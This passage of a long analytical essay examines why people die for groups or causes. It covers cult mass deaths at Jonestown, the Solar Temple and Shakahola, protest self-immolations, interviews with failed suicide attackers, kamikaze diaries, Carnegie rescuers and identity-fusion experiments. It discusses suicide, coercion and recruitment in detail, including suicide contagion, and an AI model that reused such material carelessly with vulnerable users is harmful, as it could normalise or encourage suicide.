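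Those who agreed to die had different reasons from the members of Heaven's Gate. Jones said little about a better existence elsewhere. He told people that soldiers were coming and would torture their children, and he presented death as an act of protest. A person who believed him could choose to die while still thinking that death was the end, because Jones had made continued life seem unbearable and death seem required by loyalty. In the terms used earlier, the survival drive was outweighed, partly by a false threat.

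Christine Miller rejected Jones's argument for mass suicide in front of everyone. She said that the children deserved to live and asked whether the community could move to the Soviet Union instead. Others shouted her down, and she died with them.

Fewer than 40 people who had been in Jonestown that morning survived. Eleven, including young children, had walked out through the jungle before the killing started, and others had left with Ryan. Two men, Odell Rhodes and Stanley Clayton, slipped away while people were dying, and an elderly woman lived because she had stayed in her cabin. Most members of Peoples Temple had never moved to Guyana. These facts don't show how often persuasion failed, because nobody knows how many of the roughly 600 adults who died would have lived if there had been no guards.

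### The Solar Temple

The Order of the Solar Temple was a secret society of mostly prosperous French speakers. Its members expected the end of the world and, later, a "transit" to a higher existence on another star or planet. In January 1989 it had 442 members in Europe, North America and the Caribbean. Its leaders, Joseph Di Mambro and Luc Jouret, died in October 1994 with 50 other people in Switzerland and Quebec.

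Police found what looked at first like a mass suicide. Wessinger reports that a Swiss magistrate reached a different conclusion about the 52 deaths:

- 15 people had killed themselves.
- 30 had been drawn into a ritual during which others killed them.
- 7 had been executed as traitors.

The dead in Switzerland included four children and three teenagers, and in Quebec the killers murdered a three-month-old baby with his parents. At most 29% of these deaths were suicides. The 30 are the hardest to classify because some may have known what the ritual was for and wanted to take part, while others probably did not. In their letters, the leaders described some of the killings as help for members who were too weak to make the journey alone, so they saw some followers' survival drive as an obstacle for other people to remove.

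The 15 resemble the members of Heaven's Gate more closely. They expected to go on existing and had come to think that the Earth was beyond saving. Both groups had also suffered a failure that threatened their beliefs. In Di Mambro's group, Tony Dutoit, the engineer who had built the equipment behind its apparitions of spiritual masters, began to tell members that the apparitions were fake. Di Mambro's son Elie also found out and spoke openly about it. Many members left and demanded their money back, newspapers attacked the group, and the police opened investigations. Di Mambro was also seriously ill.

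Most members of the Solar Temple responded to the exposure by leaving, which was usually safe, but it did not protect people who had told others the truth. The leaders responded by having the Dutoit family murdered, and Elie Di Mambro also died in 1994.

Sixteen more people, including three children, died in France in December 1995. Two of the adults, one of them a police officer, apparently shot the other 14. Five adults died in Quebec in March 1997, and three teenagers in the family lived, reportedly because they told their parents they did not want to die. The later deaths are puzzling because by then every member could have read that most of the dead in 1994 were murder victims. Those who still went ahead must have distrusted the police and the press at least as much as they trusted the doctrine, so a general distrust of arguments protects people only if they also distrust their own side's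 arguments.

In those two years, 68 people died, and five more deaths in 1997 brought the total to 73, or about 17% of the 1989 membership. The comparison is rough because some people joined after 1989 and some of the victims had already left the group.

### Shakahola

Kenyan courts have recently begun to rule on the deaths of followers of Paul Mackenzie, who founded the Good News International Church. In 2023 police found mass graves in Shakahola forest, where he had told followers that they would meet Jesus if they fasted to death. Prosecutors and Mackenzie's lawyers both plan to appeal in the manslaughter case, so some of what follows could change.

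In October 2026 the High Court ruled on 191 murder counts against Mackenzie and 30 co-accused (Capital FM, 2026, *Court delivers judgment in Shakahola mass killings case*). It convicted him and 28 others, and found that the group had enforced the fasting through religious control (Dladla, 2026, *Kenya Shakahola case*). He received a 200-year sentence in November. Prosecutors described the 191 victims as children when they brought the murder charges in 2024. If that is right, none of them could have chosen to die in any sense relevant here, whatever they had been taught.

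In a separate case, a Mombasa court found Mackenzie guilty on 27 November of the manslaughter of 123 followers. Inquisitr's *Kenyan court convicts Paul Mackenzie of manslaughter in 123 deaths* (2026) quotes the finding that he gave directions to fast and decided "the order in which people were to die". It also mentions an unconfirmed local report that the court acquitted him over 115 other deaths. If so, the two cases together cover 429 deaths. The court acquitted 60 other defendants on all counts, according to The Standard's *Mackenzie guilty of 123 manslaughter deaths*.

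*Paul Mackenzie convicted of manslaughter of 123 Shakahola followers* (2026), in the Ghanaian newspaper The New Statesman, reports that the court found Mackenzie had systematically persuaded followers to die in a suicide pact. Any adults who agreed to die are therefore most likely to be among these 123. Prosecutors said that children were to die first, then women, then men, with Mackenzie last. As at Jonestown, a parent who kept fasting may already have lost a child. Unlike Applewhite, Mackenzie was alive when the police came, which makes it harder to tell whether he believed what he preached.

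That same week, a court convicted Mackenzie on all five counts in a terrorism case, including radicalisation, according to allAfrica's *Mackenzie, Spouse, Second-in-Command Convicted On All Five Counts in Shakahola Terrorism Case* (2026). It also convicted other defendants, including his wife and deputy, on various counts. Another court found him guilty of cruelty to children and assault but acquitted him of child torture.

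Mackenzie says he did not force anyone to fast. Early in the case, prosecutors said armed guards had made sure nobody broke the fast or left the forest, and post-mortem examinations in 2023 found that some victims, including children, had died by violence. Rescuers also found people alive, some of whom refused food, which suggests that at least a few adults were still fasting by choice, although starvation impairs judgement. A person who agreed to fast on the first day might have been unable to reconsider weeks later, when the drive to survive was strongest.

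We cannot tell from the verdicts which adults were persuaded and which were coerced. A manslaughter conviction shows that Mackenzie was responsible for a death, but not what the person who died believed. The reported acquittals do not mean that the other 115 people chose freely, since prosecutors may have been unable to prove how they died.

### Which deaths test persuasion

The four groups look alike in news reports, but most of the people who died were in very different positions.

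| | Heaven's Gate, 1997 | Jonestown, 1978 | Solar Temple, 1994 | Shakahola |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 39 | 918 | 52 | at least 429 |
| Children | none | about 300 | at least 5, and 3 teenagers | 191, as charged |
| Killed by others | none known | the children, 5 at the airstrip, unknown number of adults | 37 | the 191 murder victims, perhaps others |
| Under threat | none known | most or all adults | unclear | probably many |
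| Adults who apparently agreed | 39 | unknown, at most about 600 | 15, perhaps some of the 30 in the ritual | unknown |
| Refused or escaped | most people who ever joined | fewer than 40 on the day | most members | some, number unknown |

The deaths in these columns total more than 1,400. Investigators have identified only 54 of the dead, 39 in California and 15 in the Solar Temple, as adults who killed themselves without any known force or threat. Other adults certainly did the same at Jonestown, and probably at Shakahola, but counting all the adults there as persuaded would greatly exaggerate how often an argument or a leader overcomes the survival drive.

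Heaven's Gate is the best evidence about persuasion, but its members were persuaded above all that they would not die, so their deaths provide little evidence about whether a leader can talk people into accepting the end of their existence. Jonestown might provide more, since Jones relied much less on an afterlife, but he also relied on guards and on the killing of children. None of the four cases clearly shows free adults who think death is final agreeing to die because a leader asks them to, which would be the most informative evidence.

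Mass deaths in religious groups don't show what share of ordinary people could be persuaded to die. If members are free to leave, those who stay will be unusually committed, so their deaths show what a small, selected minority will do. The dead will include many who never agreed to die if the group prevents members from leaving.

Choosing four groups because people died in them creates a similar problem. Illness in a leader, failed promises and hostility from outsiders recur in these groups, but they are also common in religious movements that end quietly. Wessinger also studied Chen Tao, a Taiwanese group in Texas whose prophecy of God's arrival failed in public in 1998. Police and reporters were watching for a mass suicide, but the leader admitted that he had been wrong, and his followers did not kill themselves.

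## Martyrs, suicide attackers and rescuers: records and interviews

In *Suicide* (1897), the French sociologist Émile Durkheim used the term altruistic suicide for deaths that result from belonging to a group too completely. He thought many suicides in modern Europe had the opposite cause, a lack of ties to other people. His altruistic cases included servants whose duty was to die when their master did, and soldiers, who in his day killed themselves more often than civilians. He argued that armies teach people to set little value on their own lives.

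Durkheim defined suicide as any death that a person knowingly brought about, whatever the reason. By this definition, a soldier who marched to certain death for his regiment and a man who died in despair were both suicides. The definition is too broad for judging the survival drive, because the two men may have felt quite differently about dying.

### Accepting death and wanting it

People who face death for others may accept a risk of dying, accept certain death, or seek death. In *How many suicide terrorists are suicidal?*, the psychologist McCauley (2014) distinguishes being willing to die for a cause from wanting to die to escape one's troubles.

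People accept a risk of death much more easily than certain death. The Carnegie Medal honours civilians in the United States and Canada who risk their lives to save someone else, and *Psychopathy to Altruism* reports that 12 of the 94 people who received it in 2016, or about 13%, died in the attempt. In the invented model from the first section, certain death has a weight of 150 against acting. A 13% risk of death has a weight of only about 20, so a benefit of 30 is enough to make the agent act with its survival drive intact. Most rescues are probably less dangerous than these, since the medal goes only to people who took extraordinary risks.

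Someone who accepts certain death for an aim and someone who seeks death can behave identically. If the aim stops requiring their death, the first should be glad to live, while the second would go ahead anyway or look for another occasion. Records seldom describe such a moment, but the 1998 Nairobi bombing, discussed below, may have produced one.

### How few supporters die this way

In *Self-Immolation in Context, 1963-2012*, the sociologist Biggs (2012) collected reports of 569 people who killed themselves in protest, or injured themselves in a way likely to be fatal, between 1919 and 2012. He calls such an act "self-immolation" if the person acted publicly, for a collective cause and without meaning to hurt anyone else. The last condition is the main difference from a suicide attack, which Biggs's *Dying without Killing* (2005) calls a weapon of war. His newspaper and newswire searches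 miss deaths that no journalist reported. Biggs's *Dying for a cause—alone?* puts the number of self-immolations since 1963 at several hundred and perhaps as many as 3,000. Even 3,000 would be fewer than 100 a year, compared with more than 700,000 suicides of all kinds a year.

Such deaths are also rare within the movements concerned. Over three dozen Tibetans died or were gravely injured in protests between March 2011 and June 2012, about 1 in 150,000 of the five to six million Tibetans in China. Campaign groups have since counted more than 150 cases, which would be about 1 in 37,000.

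Most of these Tibetans presumably never considered such an act. Biggs excluded even people whom police or friends stopped at the last moment, because he suspected that many of these attempts were more for show. His data therefore can't be used to measure how often people change their minds.

Records of protest suicides show that one death can encourage others. In 1963 newspapers around the world printed a photograph of the death of Thích Quảng Đức, a Buddhist monk in South Vietnam. Biggs found that the annual rate of protest suicides from then until 1970 was 17 times that of 1919 to 1962, and still eight times as high without South Vietnam. Editors may have become more likely to report protest suicides, but the increase is large and resembles the rise in suicides after other heavily publicised deaths.

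The best-known count of suicide attacks comes from the Chicago Project on Security and Threats (CPOST) at the University of Chicago. The CORGIS Dataset Project, which distributes some of CPOST's data, gives a total of 4,814 attacks in over 40 countries between 1982 and September 2015. UChicago News' *Chicago Project on Security & Terrorism creates first annual report* reports 504 attacks in 2014, 40% of them in Iraq. CPOST's *The Database on Suicide Attacks (DSAT)* extends the records to 2019 and requires two independent sources to confirm each attack.

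One attack can involve several attackers. The Israeli psychologist Ariel Merari counted 2,937 attackers in 2,622 attacks between 1981 and 2008. At the same ratio, CPOST's 4,814 attacks would have involved about 5,400 people.

McCauley lists 216 Palestinian attackers between 1981 and 2008. The West Bank and Gaza had roughly 1.5 million adults in the early 2000s, and in some polls more than half supported such attacks, which suggests about one attacker for every 3,500 supporters. However, telling a pollster that you support an attack requires no sacrifice, and nobody asked most of these supporters to carry one out.

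The share can be much higher among people who have already taken up arms. The Tamil Tigers, a separatist army in Sri Lanka's civil war, reportedly chose suicide attackers from their own fighters. The Sri Lankan defence ministry, their enemy, counted 378 suicide attackers between 2006 and 2008. That would be between 1% and 4% of the Tigers' fighters if they had between 10,000 and 30,000.

### What failed attackers told researchers

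Between 2002 and 2005, Merari's team interviewed 15 Palestinians who had agreed to carry out a suicide attack and survived, along with 14 local commanders who had organised such attacks (Merari, Fighel and colleagues, 2009, *Making Palestinian “Martyrdom Operations”/“Suicide Attacks”*). Psychologists also tested the 15 and compared them with 12 militants imprisoned for other offences, matched for age, education, marital status, organisation and time in jail. McCauley and Moskalenko (2010) give the results in *Do Suicide Terrorists Have Personality Problems?*, a review of Merari's book *Driven to Death*.

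| Assessment | Would-be attackers (15) | Other militants (12) |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidant-dependent personality | 60% | 17% |
| Depressive symptoms | 53% | 8% |
| Suicidal tendencies | 40% | 0% |
| Impulsive and unstable | 27% | 67% |
| Psychopathic tendencies | 0% | 25% |

The groups were tiny, so 53% is eight people and 8% is one. If the two kinds of militant did not differ in depressive symptoms, a gap that wide would turn up by chance about 2% of the time. Merari looked at several traits, which makes a chance result somewhat more likely. Both groups were in prison, so prison alone can't explain the gap, but some of the 15 may have become depressed because they had failed or turned back.

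Avoidant-dependent people fear embarrassment and let others make decisions for them. McCauley and Moskalenko doubt the diagnosis because a personality disorder has to cause distress or interfere with daily life, and these men had never asked for help. They also find it hard to reconcile with the organisers' report that about half of the attackers volunteered. This second objection is weaker than it looks, because nine of the 15 had the diagnosis and seven had joined because a recruiter approached them, so as few as two of the nine may have volunteered.

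Dependence could help explain people like Majed (a pseudonym), an 18-year-old who was about to study abroad when a local commander asked him to carry out an attack. He disliked the idea but did not know how to refuse the commander to his face, so he agreed and hoped to leave the country first. Police arrested him the day before he might have been sent. Nobody had persuaded him that his death would be good or that he would survive it, and his consent is poor evidence of whether he would have carried out the attack.

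Salah told a recruiter that he did not want to die. He agreed after many more meetings, and said he finally decided while alone in a mosque, reading verses about martyrdom. Merari and colleagues think he agreed because he could not refuse people he saw as authorities. Both explanations could be true, but Salah himself gives only the first. *Ordinary People and Death Work* (2006), another interview study, likewise describes its subjects as ordinary people, some of whom were responding to a personal problem that they could have dealt with in another way.

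The organisers are an interesting comparison because they shared the attackers' cause and much of their religion. Nine of the 14 said they were unwilling to die in a suicide attack themselves. One explained, "For me life is something basic." The other five said they were willing in principle, but that their work as commanders mattered more. All 14 had accepted a serious risk that Israeli forces would kill them. The nine were therefore willing to risk death for the cause but refused certain death, even though they believed in martyrdom.

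### Those who turned back

Court records described 61 recruits whom these organisers had prepared, of whom 22 (36%) abandoned the mission. Among recruits whom an organiser had approached, 56% dropped out, compared with 16% of volunteers. Ten of the 15 would-be attackers told interviewers that they had hesitated after agreeing, but the organisers said that hesitant recruits were rare or did not exist. The organisers may have wanted to avoid looking manipulative, or the recruits may have hidden their doubts.

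People refused more than 36% of the time, because the 61 had all said yes at some point. Organisers often had to ask several people before one agreed. One man accepted, went home to say goodbye to his parents and never came back.

Fear usually peaked on the last day. Rafik had volunteered and had threatened to join another group if his own did not send him soon. Halfway to the target he began to lose his nerve, thought of his family and friends, and turned back. His partner Ali felt brave that morning but grew more hesitant the further he went. The standard account among psychologists who study conflicting motives is that as a goal comes closer, the pull towards it and the urge to avoid it both grow, but the urge to avoid it grows faster. A volunteer's promise, made weeks earlier in safety, is therefore weak evidence about whether he has overcome his survival drive.

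Accidental delays gave some recruits time to reconsider. While waiting for a taxi, Ramzi thought about his mother's grief and decided to go home. A curfew kept Jamal and another man in a mosque, where they began talking to each other for the first time and agreed to give up. Merari and colleagues think Ramzi might have gone through with the attack if a taxi had come at once. Nobody can know that, but it fits the evidence that barriers and delays save lives in ordinary suicidal crises.

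Families were another obstacle. Eight of the ten organisers who answered a question about families said they would have to cancel an attack if the recruit's family found out, because the family would do anything to stop it. Joseph Felter and Brian Fishman found that among foreigners who joined al-Qaeda in Iraq, only 18% of those who came through a relative had volunteered for a suicide mission. The share ranged from 58% to 100% for those who came through acquaintances, activists or the internet. Relatives may discourage such missions, or people who join alongside family may have more to live for.

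All these interviews are biased because the successful attackers died and could not be interviewed. People who hesitate are more likely to survive, so fear was probably less common among those who died than among those interviewed. Merari and colleagues mention two volunteers who ignored instructions to find a crowded place and each killed one person who happened to be nearby. The researchers suspect that these two mainly wanted to die.

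### Were the attackers suicidal to begin with?

The criminologist Lankford (2014) argues in *Précis of The Myth of Martyrdom* that suicide attackers are typically suicidal before they take up the cause. He compared attackers from several continents with people who die by ordinary suicide or murder-suicide, and found the same mental health problems, personal crises, coercion and hidden self-destructive urges. If he is right, the cause gave people who already wanted to die a reason that their community would honour, rather than overcoming a healthy survival drive.

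McCauley replies that Lankford lists 142 attackers with risk factors for suicide, and that his book describes only about 40 of them in detail. Since at least 3,500 people had carried out suicide attacks, McCauley suggests that perhaps 1% were suicidal. But this assumes that every attacker whose private life nobody examined had no suicidal wishes, which is no safer than assuming the opposite. Merari's figure of 40% comes from directly examining 15 people, six of whom had suicidal tendencies, mostly too mild for a diagnosis. Even a random sample that small would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 20% to 64%.

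Robert Pape, the political scientist who founded CPOST, wrote in HuffPost that fewer than 5% of suicide attackers had the major depression associated with ordinary suicide. His team relied on documents and martyrs' videos, and the videos are poor evidence about depression because armed groups make them as propaganda. His stronger argument is that mental illness occurs everywhere at fairly steady rates, whereas suicide attacks typically begin when a foreign occupation begins and fall sharply when it ends. Mental illness therefore can't explain when and where campaigns happen, but it could still help explain which few people, out of the millions living under an occupation, take part.

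The anthropologist Scott Atran objected that Lankford drew broad conclusions about personality from limited and doubtful material, and underrated strategy, ideology and the influence of groups. In *What Sustains Wars*, Atran (2025) attributes willingness to die mainly to identity fusion, a feeling of being one with a group, and to sacred values, which people refuse to trade for material gain. Majed's case supports Atran on how much the situation matters, but Majed was hoping to leave for university, which suggests little fusion or sacred commitment.

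The evidence best supports a mixture of motives. Some recruits wanted to die, others could not say no, and others were committed to the cause but afraid of dying for it. Those who wanted to die would have had to hide it, because most organisers said they rejected suicidal candidates. Islam also forbids suicide as an escape from personal troubles, but calling the attack martyrdom removes that prohibition, as Humphrey's account of cultural defences would predict.

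### Japan's wartime pilots

Japan began organised suicide attacks by air in October 1944, when it was losing the Pacific war, and nearly 4,000 airmen died in them. Merari does not count the airmen as suicide terrorists, because they served in regular units in a conventional war. McCauley and Moskalenko think the psychological difference between the airmen and suicide terrorists may be small, because the Tamil Tigers were also organised much like an army.

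Many of the pilots were officially volunteers, but the anthropologist Emiko Ohnuki-Tierney, who studied the diaries of young men drafted from universities, shows that some were pressured into it and some had not volunteered at all. Officers asked for volunteers in front of the whole unit, and anyone who held back risked contempt or a posting where he would probably die anyway. Kenjirō Kuroda decided not to volunteer but found his name on the list, because his superior had proudly reported that every man had come forward.

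The diaries also show that a pilot could go to his death without accepting the official reason for it. Ichizō Hayashi, a Christian, wrote that he could not honestly say he wished to die for the emperor, but that the matter had been settled for him. Hachirō Sasaki had read Marx and hoped that a better Japan would follow the destruction of the old one. The historian Yuki Tanaka found several motives in pilots' writings, including defending the country, duty to parents, solidarity with other pilots and contempt for cowardice. Last letters are less reliable than private diaries, since the writers knew that censors and grieving parents would read them. The diarists were also unusually well educated, while most of the pilots who died were younger and had less schooling.

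By 1945 a Japanese pilot had a poor chance of surviving the war on ordinary missions, so these deaths are weaker evidence that the survival drive gave way. In the invented model, an agent that already faces an 80% chance of death loses only the remaining fifth of 150, or 30, by accepting certain death. Loyalty or fear of disgrace could quite easily outweigh 30, and an order backed by punishment adds coercion.

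Some kamikaze pilots came back. Commanders allowed pilots to return if they could not find a target or had engine trouble, so nobody can tell how many of those who returned had changed their minds. Tomoji Sasaki, an army corporal, went out on nine missions, returned from all of them despite his superiors' anger, and lived until 2016.

### A doubt about martyrdom in Nairobi

In August 1998 al-Qaeda bombed the American embassy in Nairobi and killed more than 200 people. One of the attackers, Mohamed al-Owhali, had expected to die and go straight to paradise. His task was to help get the vehicle carrying the bomb past a guard. According to Lawrence Wright's *The Looming Tower* (2006), he realised at the scene that he had already done his part and that going forward would now be suicide, not martyrdom. He believed that suicide led to damnation, so he ran away, and he survived.

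Boudry uses the story in *Dying for your group, or for your ideas?* to support his side of the dispute with Whitehouse over beliefs and bonds. He points out that the jurists who defend such attacks do so on the technicality that the attacker aims to kill enemies and his own death is incidental. Al-Owhali seems to have applied this rule to himself and concluded that he was not permitted to die once his death no longer served the attack.

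If his account is accurate, he had accepted death without seeking it, and the doctrine that led him towards death also stopped him, by making him fear hell. His loyalty to al-Qaeda presumably did not change in those few seconds, but what he expected after death did. In the invented model, q, his credence that the act would end his existence, may have stayed close to zero throughout. The model would count his fear of hell as a change in G, the good he expected from the act.

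Al-Owhali may also have been afraid. The recruits Merari studied grew more afraid as they neared the target, and some people who backed out gave a reason other than fear. One man said his device had failed, and another said he wanted to wait until his sister came home from abroad. For a man who had promised to be a martyr, a religious scruple is a more honourable reason to run than terror. Al-Owhali gave his explanation after his arrest, and Wright and then Boudry retold it. It is good evidence that he knew the rule, but weaker evidence that the rule made him run. Fear and the rule could both have played a part, if fear prompted him to look for a reason to stop and he found one in his religion.

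Rafik turned back even though his religion gave him a reason to ignore his fear. He told the interviewer that hesitation was the work of Satan and that a martyr had to overcome it. A believer who thinks this way has learned to treat the survival drive as a temptation, so he may take stronger fear as a reason to resist harder.

*The myth of the myth of martyrdom* (Sela and Shackelford, 2014) also criticises Lankford for neglecting religious belief as a cause. But people can die for a cause without expecting paradise. All of Merari's organisers named Israeli actions as the main reason young Palestinians volunteered, and only two put paradise or love of martyrdom first. Nearly three quarters of the protesters in Biggs's records had no apparent religious affiliation, and he concludes that neither heavenly rewards nor indoctrination by an organisation can fully explain such deaths.

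Those protesters may be better evidence than the religious groups in the previous section that people who think death is final can choose it for a cause. However, news reports rarely include what a person believed about death, and someone with no known religion may still expect an afterlife. The reports also don't reliably mention depression. Protesters could also be badly wrong about what their protests would achieve. After several followers of the Falun Gong spiritual movement took part in such a protest in Beijing in 2001, the Chinese government used it to turn public opinion against the movement and repressed the movement much more heavily.

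### Rescuers who did not stop to think

Attackers and protesters usually have days or weeks to reconsider, but many rescuers act almost at once. For *Risking Your Life without a Second Thought*, Rand and Epstein (2014) collected press interviews in which 51 Carnegie Medal recipients explained why they had acted. The researchers asked 312 people to rate the recipients' statements, mixed with others about everyday decisions, from 1 (intuitive and fast) to 7 (reasoned and slow).

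The rescuers' statements averaged 2.61, compared with 2.84 for statements by people who had followed their intuition in ordinary life and 6.23 for statements by people who had reasoned carefully. Christine Marty, a student who saved a 69-year-old woman from a car in a flash flood, said, "I'm thankful I was able to act and not think about it." A computer count gave a similar result, finding words to do with restraint in 13.5% of the rescuers' statements, 8% of the intuitive ones and 40% of the deliberate ones.

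To test whether the rescuers acted quickly only because they had to, Rand and Epstein asked another 106 people to read descriptions of the emergencies and estimate how much time each rescuer had. In 36 of the 51 cases the typical estimate was at least a minute, and the rescuers in those cases sounded just as intuitive. A minute would have been enough for many people to have second thoughts, although strangers' estimates from a summary are only a rough guide to how much time the rescuers thought they had.

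Rand and Epstein suggest that people get used to helping because it usually benefits them among friends, relatives and colleagues, and that the habit carries over to emergencies where helping could kill them. On this account, helping is a fixed disposition, rather like the fear of snakes, and it competes with the survival drive before reasoning has much influence on either. The drive need not be weak for someone to help. Kermit Kubitz, who fought off a man armed with a knife to protect a girl in a bakery, remembered thinking that the man could kill him too.

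People may also differ in how strong this impulse is. *Unselfish traits and social decision-making patterns characterize six populations* (2023) compared 347 people who had taken serious risks or made serious sacrifices for others, including 27 Carnegie rescuers, with ordinary volunteers, and found that unselfish traits distinguished the two groups. Someone who cares more about a stranger's life has a stronger motive to attempt a rescue, and that motive can outweigh a normal fear of death.

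Lankford excludes rescuers from his argument because they act on reflex to save others and do not intend to die. McCauley asks why someone who acts without thinking should be more heroic than someone who knowingly chooses death. Lankford's distinction is still useful for understanding the survival drive, because a person who jumps into a river to save someone has not been argued out of wanting to live, and most Carnegie rescuers survive.

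The interviews rely on fallible memory, and Rand and Epstein accept that what people say about a decision may not match how they made it. Modesty could also lead rescuers to say that they just acted, even if they had hesitated. The interviews include only rescuers who survived and whom the press chose to quote. The Carnegie Hero Fund honours people who attempted a rescue and has no list of bystanders who felt afraid and stayed where they were.

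## Experiments and surveys on willingness to die for a group or cause

Experiments on real self-sacrifice would be unethical, so researchers have, with few exceptions, measured whether people endorse it (Library of Social Science, 2016). A psychologist can describe an imaginary emergency to several hundred people and count those who say they would hold back, which nobody can do for all the bystanders in real emergencies. The drawback is that this method records what people say they would do rather than what they actually do.

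### Measuring identity fusion

Much of this research concerns identity fusion, a felt oneness with a group or cause. In the original test, people choose from five pictures of a small circle, which stands for the self, and a large one, which stands for the group. The circles are apart in the first picture and overlap more in each later one. In the last, the small circle is entirely inside the large one, and only people who choose this picture count as fused. In early studies, about 40% of Spaniards chose it for their country, compared with about 20% of Americans. In later versions of the test, people drag the small circle across a screen or rate how much they agree with seven statements such as "I am one with my country".

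In theory, fusion differs from group identification, the more familiar attachment that leads people to take criticism of their football club as a personal insult. The theory holds that people who identify with a group see its members, including themselves, as more or less interchangeable, while fused people keep a strong sense of who they are, feel personally responsible for the group, and care about its members as individuals, much as they would about relatives.

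The usual measure of willingness to die is another set of seven statements, some about fighting people who threaten the group and others about giving up one's life for it. Someone who would fight but not die can therefore score fairly high. Whitehouse (2018), in *Four things we need to know about extreme self-sacrifice*, accepts that a person can be willing to do one without the other, but defends the combined scale because fusion has repeatedly predicted the score.

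### Dying for five strangers

Dilemmas avoid that problem because the choice is only about dying. Most are versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In one experiment, 62 students at Spain's distance-learning university, with an average age of 33, first completed the circles test and a questionnaire about identification with Spain. They then imagined a trolley about to kill five Spaniards and chose whether to stop it by giving their own lives. Eighteen of the 24 fused students (75%) chose to die, compared with nine of the other 38 (24%). Identification with Spain made no difference once the researchers controlled for fusion.

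In a larger experiment, 207 students could save five Europeans by dying themselves or by letting one Spaniard die instead. Of the fused students, 63% chose to die, compared with 24% of the others. In a further experiment, fused Spaniards were willing to die for five Europeans but not for five Americans, so they did not simply place little value on their lives.

*Contemplating the Ultimate Sacrifice* (Swann, Gómez et al., 2014) reports seven more experiments with new dilemmas. In one, participants imagined that they were about to die and could escape only by luring five compatriots into the danger. More than 90% said that the moral choice was to sacrifice themselves, but only strongly fused people tended to say they would do it. The rest tended to admit they would do something they thought wrong, which suggests that they were not just trying to look good.

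Strongly fused people still cared about self-preservation, but they cared more about the others than weakly fused people did. In the terms used earlier, their survival drive was outweighed, not weakened. They also paid little attention to how many people their death would save, whereas weakly fused people were more willing to die when it would save more.

When the researchers hurried people, strongly fused participants became more willing to sacrifice themselves and weakly fused participants became less willing. The weakly fused participants' first impulse was evidently to live, and time to think led some of them to choose death, which is a mild case of people reasoning their way past the survival drive. Time to think had the opposite effect on strongly fused participants, who seem to have weighed self-preservation against loyalty when they could reflect.

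*What makes a group worth dying for* (2014), a multinational study by some of the same researchers, claims that fusion can override the survival instinct. The dilemmas cannot show this because they test only part of the survival drive. Participants considered a hypothetical death on a screen, with no danger to trigger the fear and pain that hold people back in practice.

### How strong the link is

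Varmann and colleagues (2023), in *How identity fusion predicts extreme pro-group orientations*, combined 90 studies with 36,880 participants. The average correlation between fusion and extreme attitudes or intentions was 0.50, compared with 0.37 for identification. Squaring these correlations shows that fusion accounts for about 25% of the variation in those attitudes or intentions, and identification for about 14%. The correlation between fusion and willingness to fight, die or make sacrifices was 0.49.

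Results varied widely between studies, and sampling error accounted for less than 10% of that variation. The correlation between fusion and willingness was 0.74 in Italy and 0.17 in Britain, though only two Italian studies and one British study contributed. Of the 90 studies, 57 came from Spain. Most studies measured fusion and willingness at the same time, which leaves open whether one causes the other.

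Fusion's lead over identification is also less secure than it looks. It was large in published studies and absent in unpublished ones, which could mean that researchers or journals set aside results that did not favour fusion. However, when Varmann and colleagues looked only at studies that measured both, fusion still led by 0.48 to 0.37, and whether a study had been published made no clear difference. The lead also depends on which questionnaires are compared. The seven fusion statements did no better than the most widely used identification scale, and the circles test did worse than most identification scales. Varmann and colleagues, some of whom had helped develop fusion theory, acknowledge that their fusion scale and the leading identification scale may measure much the same thing.

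Heger and Gaertner (2018), in *Testing the identity synergy principle*, found that fused people also report more willingness to sacrifice the group for themselves, which is a more awkward result for the theory. If self and group feel like one thing, a person might protect either at the other's expense. That is hard to reconcile with the luring dilemma, in which strongly fused people tended to choose their own death over the deaths of five compatriots. Some people who score high on fusion may be readier to endorse drastic acts of any kind. In a study that measured only willingness to die for the group, that readiness would look like devotion.

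### Fusion, sacred values and moral convictions

Besides fusion, researchers have studied sacred values, which people refuse to trade for material gain, and moral convictions, which rest on a personal sense of right and wrong. *Why True Believers Make the Ultimate Sacrifice* (Martel, Buhrmester and colleagues, 2021) compared both with fusion in six online studies about gun control and abortion. Participants on both sides said how willing they were to fight and die for their position.

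Each number below is the increase in willingness (on a scale from 1 to 7) for each extra point on one measure when the other two stay the same. A dash means no statistically clear link.

| Study | Issue and country | People | Fusion | Sacred values | Moral convictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Guns, United States | 291 | 0.18 | 0.08 | – |
| 2 | Guns, United States | 108 | 0.37 | – | – |
| 3 | Guns, United States | 113 | 0.14 (borderline) | – | – |
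| 4 | Abortion, United States | 275 | 0.29 | – | – |
| 5 | Abortion, United States | 288 | 0.35 | – | 0.24 |
| 6 | Abortion, Spain | 197 | 0.24 | – | – |

Fusion was the best predictor throughout, but all three measures together explained only 12% to 28% of the differences in willingness. The measures also correlated with one another (0.26 to 0.72), so it is hard to attribute the result to any one of them. Martel and colleagues suggest that fusion may have predicted willingness best partly because its statements are positive ("I am strong because of my position"), whereas the sacred-value statements are refusals. People who tend to agree with stirring statements would score high on both fusion and willingness.

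In the Spanish study, some participants received feedback, supposedly from psychologists, that they were mistaken about their own personality. The link between fusion and willingness was about three times as strong in this group as among people who got no feedback (0.43 against 0.14). The feedback had nothing to do with abortion and gave no reason to die for the cause. If the result holds up, challenging how committed people see themselves can make them more extreme without changing their beliefs about the cause.

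### Does shared suffering bind people for good?

The anthropologist Harvey Whitehouse thinks that fusion comes largely from going through painful or frightening experiences together. Whitehouse, Jong and colleagues (2017), in *The evolution of extreme cooperation via shared dysphoric experiences*, built a mathematical model of how such a tendency could evolve among people who are not related. Groups in the model have either good or bad fortune and then face a joint task, such as a fight with another group. If P is the group's success in the task, from 0 to 1, and h is the importance of its earlier fortune, its chance of survival is proportional to

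h + (1 − h)P after good fortune, and (1 − h)P after bad fortune.

Suppose h is 0.3 and extra effort raises P from 0.5 to 0.6. The fortunate group's chance of success rises by 11%, from 0.65 to 0.72, and the unfortunate group's by 20%, from 0.35 to 0.42. Because the proportional gain is larger for the unfortunate group, selection favours people who give more after shared hardship. The effect is stronger in small groups and in contests with other groups than in struggles against nature. On this account, readiness to die for comrades is an evolved disposition that competes with the survival drive under the conditions that favour it.

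The supporting surveys found much weaker effects than the model might suggest. Among 725 English football fans, supporters of losing teams were more willing than supporters of winning teams to die for a fellow fan in a trolley dilemma, but the correlation was 0.12, which accounts for less than 2% of the variation. Whitehouse and colleagues also doubt the proposal in *What makes a group worth dying for* that fused people simply mistake their comrades for kin. In a 2011 survey of Libyan rebels, front-line fighters were more likely to say they were most fused with other fighters than with their own families.

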